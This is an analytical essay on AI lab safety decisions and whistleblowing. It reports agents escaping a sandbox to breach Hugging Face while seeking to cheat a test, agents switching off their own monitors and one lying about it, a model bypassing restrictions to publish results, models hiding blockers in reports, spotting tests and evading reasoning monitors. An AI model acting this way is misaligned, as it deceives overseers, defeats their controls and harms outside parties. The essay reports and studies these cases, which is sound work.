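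This time the warning included test results. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The public reports don't identify the evaluations. Jain also gave the public explanation for scrapping the launch, but it remains unclear who made the decision and whether anyone inside the company argued for a release.

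The decision is consistent with what OpenAI promised in 2025. OpenAI had previously tracked problems such as deception and unreliability without letting them block a launch, but this time they apparently blocked a major one. The decision doesn't show that OpenAI would now stop a launch because a few experienced people felt uneasy, since the safety team in 2026 could point to two evaluations on which the new model did worse than the old one, whereas the testers in 2025 had only their impressions.

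OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused some of its training. Altman had backed a call for the industry to slow down, and the company's annual developer conference was the next day. Releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have been embarrassing at any time, but that month it could have been disastrous. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice under less pressure. The pressure may also have affected the company's culture by making managers more willing to listen to a safety team that would have raised the same concerns anyway.

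OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and the day after the announcement OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model it described as having "near-Astra intelligence". GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

### Where the bar was

The released GPT-6 Astra also had problems with scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined it in simulated hacking exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests GPT-6 Astra continued even after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds.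 The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite these results but withheld a successor that was worse on two tests.

This suggests that the company judged GPT-6.1 Astra at least partly by comparison with the previous model. This standard is easy to apply and prevents large steps backwards, but it can let small ones accumulate. Suppose one model exceeds its permissions in 4 per cent of 500 test runs, and the next in 5 per cent. The difference of five runs could easily be chance, so the company reasonably calls the two models similar. But if the true rate rises by one percentage point with each release, it will go from 4 to 14 per cent over ten releases, even though no single comparison looked alarming. This would be a statistical form of normalisation of deviance.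 A company can guard against it by also setting a fixed limit that no model may exceed.

### What became of the model

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra in its planned form, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came less than two months after the cancellation and days before the stock market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new model as the one for users' hardest projects, close to the role the company had intended for GPT-6.1 Astra.

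The successor seems to have kept a version of one of GPT-6.1 Astra's two shortcomings, inaccurate reporting to the user. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, a model might say that it had finished a spreadsheet without mentioning that it could not open one of the source files. Because OpenAI compared the new model with the released GPT-6 Astra, the finding does not show how much it improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problem, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "Blocker Deception".

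OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make good scores less reassuring. thezvi argues that OpenAI is falling behind if its models score the same as before, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. If he is right, companies will have more need than in 2025 for the kind of judgement that OpenAI overrode that year.

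Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers found the model got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI acknowledged room for improvement but believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute changes to the model. That may well be true, and the complaints concerned usefulness more than safety. But late changes also create a safety problem, because an evaluation of an earlier version may not describe the one released. After what it learned in 2025 about combining small changes, OpenAI has good reason to repeat at least its most important tests on the final version.

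### The decisions nobody hears about

At other companies, outsiders mostly see published documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model and its safety tests, until April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Outsiders can't tell from these dates how carefully either company tested its model, whether anyone there raised a concern before the launch, or what happened to any concern that was raised.

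Even OpenAI's three decisions are a poor sample of its behaviour. The GPT-4o complaints became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the sycophancy review exists because millions of people had already noticed the fault. When an evaluator raises a doubt, a manager agrees, and the team fixes the problem before launch, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose two companies each deal with 40 internal objections in a year:

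| What happened to the objection | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Managers acted on it quietly | 30 | 2 |
| Managers acted on it publicly | 2 | 2 |
| Managers rejected it and no harm became known | 6 | 34 |
| Managers rejected it and harm became public | 2 | 2 |

A few public cases don't show how often a company acts on warnings from its staff. If two companies each received 40 objections, company A might act on 80 per cent of them and company B on only 10 per cent. Outsiders might still see four cases at each, two in which managers listened and two in which they should have listened but did not. They would need to know about the other 36 at each company to tell the two apart. A company that wanted credit for listening could publish how many objections its staff raised before each launch, and how many of them changed the model, the safeguards or the date.

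## What companies learned from the 2026 agent incidents

An accident can reveal hidden objections, because journalists and investigators look for people who expected it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI's software scored the test, so that they could cheat.

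### The employees' emails

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange on 29 September in an article reprinted by DT Next, an Indian newspaper. The employees told the Times that OpenAI had added no security measures in response to their emails, and that for months it had dismissed similar concerns or acted on them too slowly.

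An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. His reply, as quoted, doesn't dispute the emails. More channels would have done little to help these two employees, who had already reached the people in charge. The executives answered the warning and rejected it because of the release date, so they didn't quite ignore the employees, as the Times said they had.

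The Times doesn't identify the executives who replied or explain what the employees wanted them to do, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI's own later work suggests that the employees had a point. After the break-in, the company built better monitoring and replayed the agents' recorded activity through it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, in the replay the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened by then, so the system may do worse on an unfamiliar incident.

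Outsiders who reported security flaws also had mixed experiences. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the analyst Patrick Wardle reported a different flaw through OpenAI's official programme. He says the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded well. If he is right, someone without those contacts would have waited longer. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised.

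### What staff saw before the break-in

The Indian Express, in another reprint from the New York Times, wrote that the agents had hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. That is true of the whole pattern, but people at OpenAI had seen parts of it. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
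|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service and reaching the internet without permission | The report's timeline lists no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the internal service, which had then failed | Responders took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
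| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems | Responders stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Many colleagues would probably have given the advice of 27 June, though it looks careless now. The alert came from a test that instructed models to hack, so signs of hacking would have seemed ordinary. To recognize the problem, someone would have had to notice that the agents were attacking the wrong target.

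The handling of the message board is harder to excuse. An internal team had seen agents using it in May, and responders found it again in June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This looks like what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. Each group could deal with its own part of the problem without telling the next group what it had seen, so leaders could remain unaware of the board without anyone hiding it.

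Waiting may also have made the models' behaviour worse. OpenAI kept training its models, whereas an aircraft doesn't change when an airline ignores a near miss. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a research model trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and OpenAI's system sometimes rewarded them for it. Whoever saw the first odd behaviour in May might therefore have had a chance to stop OpenAI from reinforcing it.

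### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July. That was nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

Even this discovery depended on luck. The agents set off the alert that started the response on 19 July by attacking OpenAI, in activity that played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company, which recognised some of them as credentials it had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI also knew from Hugging Face's announcement that there was an incident to compare with its own. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, or the agents had stopped after the first attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer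 to work out what had happened.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and two days later it stopped training and using the main model. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family. To stop a model quickly, a company therefore needs an accurate list of where its copies are running.

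*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports a broader pause in mid-August, along with new security measures. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which she distinguished from a fixed delay. Two weeks could be more or less time than the repairs need, so outsiders need to know what the company had to finish before it restarted. Axios also lists several senior safety staff who had recently left, including the head of safety systems, so the remaining staff would have to remember and apply the lessons.

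### Fixing a fault and questioning an assumption

The events of early July show that a competent repair can fix the known weaknesses and leave others in place. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Within about a day they had rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

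The organisational theorist Chris Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön would have called this single-loop learning, in which people correct an error but keep the aims and assumptions that produced it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room whether or not anyone is in it. In double-loop learning, people also question the assumptions, for example by asking why they are heating an empty room.

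On 5 July, the single-loop question was how the agents had got in. A double-loop question would have been why OpenAI expected isolation to hold when it was running very persistent agents with few other safeguards and had given some of them impossible tasks. Responders had good reason to start with the first question, because they had a security hole to close. But nobody seems to have been responsible for asking the second before the tests restarted.

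After the break-in, OpenAI questioned some of its assumptions, including its reliance on sandboxing. According to its technical report, it extended monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests, after previously focusing on staff's use of coding agents. It also promised to clarify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system or notify an affected company.

The most important change is that responders now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert from the monitors is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it should stop. Under the new rule, a similar alert should stop the test unless somebody can show that it is safe. The same change might have helped on the night before Challenger's launch.

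Under the rule, responders will pause some runs needlessly. Suppose the monitors page them 40 times in a month and only four of the alarms are real. If responders can clear 26 of the 36 false alarms within half an hour, they have to pause 14 runs, ten of them needlessly. Researchers who lose several days' work to a needless pause will want responders to clear alarms faster, and a tired responder may start doing so. OpenAI could watch for this by having someone recheck a sample of the dismissed alarms.

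None of these changes addresses the executives' answer to the two employees, in which they assumed that the release date was fixed and that monitoring had to fit around it. The Times first reported the exchange a month after the technical report was published. OpenAI's later willingness to delay models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, suggests that this assumption weakened. It would be more reassuring if the company had explained how it now weighs such a request against a deadline.

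### Two investigations of one incident

On 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report, three outside researchers published their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. The two reports cover quite different ground:

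| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Access | Its own staff, systems and records | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers |
| The agents' reasoning | Almost none in the agents' own words | Many quotations and a detailed reconstruction |
| Staff decisions before the attack | Dates and outcomes, with few reasons | Not among the agreed questions |
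| OpenAI's investigation and repairs | A description and a plan | Outside the scope |

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed, which it had. The people who wrote the test estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent of its programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat, and many found the message board this way. A mistake in designing a test can therefore cause the behaviour that safeguards have to contain.

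The researchers also learned how much their conclusions depended on how long they had to investigate. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice to deal with gaps in the evidence. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Ajeya Cotra told the New York Times that their view had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand the complicated way the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

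The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk said its main weakness as an analyst was that it was "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. The researchers checked what they could and warned readers that they had probably missed some errors.

Before OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak warned that the investigators would get too little access. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, similarly said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part, since it left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent, and the investigators praised its staff for their openness. That praise is probably sincere, but the investigators also wrote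 that their work depends on good relationships with companies, and a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite them back.

OpenAI let outsiders examine some of what the investigation had excluded. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to study the monitoring system as a trial for longer-term evaluation. They found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

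### What a blameless review would ask

Neither August report explains why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, or what happened to the internal team's observations in May. The outside investigators had no mandate to ask about either. OpenAI could have asked, and perhaps did, but its report focuses on technical lessons. The company wrote that it was reviewing its response processes separately and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

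Software companies often study such decisions through a blameless review. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and try to find out what made the wrong choice look right. They promise not to use the answers to punish anyone and usually refer to people by role, but they still record what each person saw and thought it meant.

OpenAI's report is blameless in the limited sense that it accuses nobody, but it omits reasoning as well as names. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words and no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. A reader learns that on-call staff advised against stopping the test but can't tell what would have changed their advice. If the staff didn't know about the observations in May, OpenAI needs to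 pass information on better, but if they knew and expected trouble for cancelling an expensive run, it needs to change how it treats people who cancel runs.

The omission is defensible. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI just before the report came out, and other states had asked it to keep documents. A published account of who thought what on 27 June could become evidence in court. Lawyers would advise almost any company to leave it out, and employees might talk more freely in a private review. But outsiders have to trust that such a review took place and went far enough.

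To go far enough, a review would have to include the executives. It could ask them, without assigning blame, what harm they thought a delay would do and what they thought could go wrong without better monitoring. A review that examined only the responders would focus on the people with the least control over the schedule. In his resignation essay, David Robinson complained that staff rarely had time to consider big changes, which gives some reason to examine the executives' decisions as well.

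### A lesson OpenAI had already learned

On 20 July, the day its responders connected the agents with Hugging Face, OpenAI happened to publish an account of an earlier problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff were using it under limited, monitored conditions when it began to misbehave in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed.

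In one case, a model had instructions to post its results only on OpenAI's internal chat. The task's rules called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and submitted its results publicly. OpenAI closed the submission promptly, but other people had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries in the public contest cited the idea. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure by switching the model off.

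OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. Its earlier safeguards had judged each action separately, and OpenAI saw that a model could take a series of individually acceptable steps towards an outcome nobody would approve. It added a monitor that looked at the whole sequence and could pause the work. In a small replay of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

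This was a good response, and by OpenAI's account it came several weeks before 20 July. So the company already knew that a persistent model might escape its restrictions, and it had a monitor that could intervene. But it had built the safeguards for staff using the model, and the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards. The post reported no serious circumvention since staff had regained access, which may have been accurate for the use it described even while agents elsewhere in the company were breaking into other people's computers.

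OpenAI took the episode as confirmation that iterative deployment works. The evidence supports this for a small, supervised group of users who can stop the model when something goes wrong. It also suggests that each team learns mainly from the failures it sees, which is a weakness of the approach. After the pause, OpenAI could have listed every other place where it ran long-running agents and checked which still relied on the old assumption.

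### Anthropic's own incidents

Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own incident, and OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to search its records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems in three cases during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access.

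Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, internal ones. It also paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn) for several weeks while it built a monitor that could block dangerous actions as they happened. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until a person could review them.

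Some of the measures in the post predated the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported both the summer's pauses and the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the transfer effort began in early April, after its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The transfer is better evidence of Anthropic's culture than a pause after an embarrassing disclosure would be, because the company gave up product work before anyone outside demanded it.

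In April Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been producing them faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent. To test whether such flaws mattered, it later trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the decision to take the flaws seriously, but it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because it concentrated the flaws far more heavily than normal training would.

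Anthropic admits that these efforts overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. It had relied mostly on one safeguard, configuring the environment correctly. It has since asked partners to check the internet connection before every test, monitor each test while it runs, and confirm beforehand that a model can solve the task. These requests go beyond fixing the original fault, which would have required only telling the partner to close the connection.

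Anthropic also acknowledged that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. The company said it was tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. It didn't explain why reviewers had dismissed them, but it did say that flaws had begun to appear faster than it could deal with them. Stricter rules may not help much if reviewers still have too many warnings to read.

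Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents after a later assessment. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them carry on, and had been reckless about possible harm. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

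This is double-loop learning about the models. Anthropic's first explanation was a fault that it could largely fix by cutting a connection. The second meant that the models might misbehave whenever the other safeguards failed. The company might never have found one of the four incidents if it had not been preparing for outside scrutiny. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January, which came to light in August while staff were assembling material for METR.

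Anthropic's agreement gives METR eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much more generous than the six days and seven questions of OpenAI's investigation, though Anthropic had the advantage of seeing how that investigation went. METR's November report on Anthropic was separate from its investigation of the incidents and covered the pace of the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

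### Disclosures in the autumn

OpenAI's changes were tested in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The response was much better than in June and July.

OpenAI then searched its older records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. It paused training of its most advanced models while it reviewed them. Around the same time, an independent group of engineers and researchers published new findings about the July attack, including that the agents had tried to message Anthropic's Claude. The two August reports had evidently missed or left out a good deal.

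Two more incidents followed in early October. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had told one agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app. While repairing a testing system, the agent treated the instruction as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

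OpenAI disclosed both incidents on 20 October, within 12 business days of each. It had set that limit in September for cases needing a minor investigation. Anthropic's January case had gone undiscovered for about seven months, so a deadline that starts only when someone notices an incident would not have revealed it sooner.

The October incidents affected the safeguard that OpenAI had strengthened after July. Its replay of the Hugging Face attack assumed that the monitors would be running, which is not true if an agent removes its monitor. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. It can turn the alerts back on without knowing this, but before it relies on them, it has to decide whether agents should be able to change the software that monitors them.

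## Internal channels and legal protection for people who report

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring didn't need an internal channel, but an evaluator might need one if failed runs disappear from the summary the day before a launch.

### A report through OpenAI's channel

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes intentional violations of company policies on testing AI safely. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model could harm people, including a worry about gaps in the launch process. Deleting the runs was misconduct if the colleague did it to protect the launch date, but a safety concern if the colleague honestly thought they were noise. The evaluator probably doesn't know why the colleague deleted them, but OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently.

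Either kind of report can go to the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company's Compliance team manages the line, and staff can exchange messages with the team without giving their names. OpenAI says it can't access metadata that would identify them. The contents of a report may still reveal who sent it if, for example, it describes logs that only three people had read.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR, then agrees with a manager on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI promises to update the person who reported within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and to share as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow.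 It may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations.

For a safety concern, Compliance consults subject experts and may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI specifies that this is not a formal investigation. Compliance must determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can close the case if they are. This limit is sensible because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule engineers about a model. It could even work in the evaluator's favor, because a panel that was never told about the time-outs clearly lacked information.

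But the policy has no deadline for this review and no provision for delaying a launch until the review ends. Compliance will tell the evaluator when the review is over, which may be weeks after the release. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way to appeal the outcome. The evaluator can still go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI first.

### When the company's lawyers receive the report

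Until January 2026, OpenAI's legal team had much more control over the channel. A company lawyer's client is the company, so a lawyer who hears that someone altered the launch papers has to consider the company's liability. If the evaluator later sues for retaliation, the same department will help defend the company. It may also claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over its discussions of the report. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit that AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers don't have to pass complaints to the government. It advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department.

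Lawyers do have some advantages as recipients of reports. They know what the law requires, and their warnings about liability may move executives more than an engineer's doubts would. But reducing liability can conflict with reducing danger. A lawyer might reasonably advise the team to stop writing about the time-outs when other teams using the tool need to read about them.

OpenAI has since given Compliance the central role. AIWI considers this a partial solution, because the policy doesn't specify how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and the executives. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said staff could also report to a board member or board committee, but the published list of channels includes neither.

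Anthropic's arrangement has a different conflict of interest, because the people who receive reports are senior leaders of a company that needs to release models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, and reports about the officer go to the company's president. The officer at least knows the safety framework well, which a lawyer might not.

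AIWI also cites a figure that might discourage people from reporting internally: 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported inside their company. But most people report internally first, including about three-quarters of those whose tips earned SEC awards. If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (25 per cent) and one of the other 25 (4 per cent). That is still a large difference, but the figures describe different groups. A company also can't easily retaliate against someone if it doesn't know they reported.

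### The two published policies compared

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long, in October 2024 and replaced it with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 and has since updated it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct generally, and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy |
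| Main recipient | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Feedback | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | No deadlines found by the Future of Life Institute |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with a possible check 30 to 45 days after some cases close | Forbidden, with no later check found by the institute |

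The difference in scope matters most to the evaluator. Anthropic has a separate, unpublished policy on breaches of the law and other misconduct. Staff can also use an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous, even though it complies with the framework, would apparently have to use one of these three. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also let staff ask informally whether something might breach the framework, which an evaluator could do with only a pattern and a guess.

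OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers subtle acts, such as isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a poor review after reporting a concern will find it hard to show that the review was retaliation. OpenAI's follow-up check may also come too early, since a manager might not decide bonuses until months after the case closes. The Future of Life Institute recommends monitoring for at least 12 months, and gave both companies zero on this point.

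The institute's overall scores out of ten are 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI, but differences this small mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which OpenAI's policy plainly offers, and correcting that would raise the company's average by about 0.25. It also gave OpenAI full marks for deadlines that don't apply to safety concerns, and removing that credit would lower the average by 0.8. Google's score is based largely on survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read.

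### The campaign for publication

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories joining, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. It asks companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies, then evidence of how well these work, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many people left the company after reporting. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that such policies contain no trade secrets and that companies such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs.

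Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

The Future of Life Institute checked nine developers for public whistleblowing policies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found full policies only at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the other seven may have published one since. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that describe how to report concerns. Meta also has a public harassment policy and told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks. Alibaba mentions its whistleblower rules in a public code of ethics, and Mistral has said it has a policy. xAI has described some of its protections but has no public policy, and the institute found none at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

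A good policy doesn't guarantee that investigators have enough time or that managers won't informally punish people who report. A former insider at one AI company told AIWI that managers were automatically told which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing. This could deter employees from even learning how to report, and a published policy would not have revealed it.

Publishing a policy also doesn't make its promises enforceable. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't make clear whether its ban on retaliation binds the company beyond what the law already requires.

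### What California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

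The act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but salespeople and contractors don't. An earlier California bill would have protected contractors, but the governor vetoed it.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

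The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof could decide a case in which the company says it dismissed the employee for a leak and the employee says the reason was an earlier warning.

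Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is such a danger or violation. The company must give the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. A quarterly briefing is no use to the evaluator four days before a launch. But it could show directors that staff keep reporting the same fault, and it doesn't depend on a manager thinking the matter worth mentioning.

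AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings. If an investigation takes four months, the law requires about four updates, while the policy guarantees only one before the case closes. OpenAI may well do more in practice, and it has to follow the law regardless of its policy. The policy is more generous than the law in letting all employees use the anonymous channel. The Future of Life Institute lists almost identical protections in an Illinois measure, SB 315.

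### What the European Union protects

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, as AIWI explains. The protection mainly benefits people in Europe, and the details vary because member states apply the directive through their own laws.

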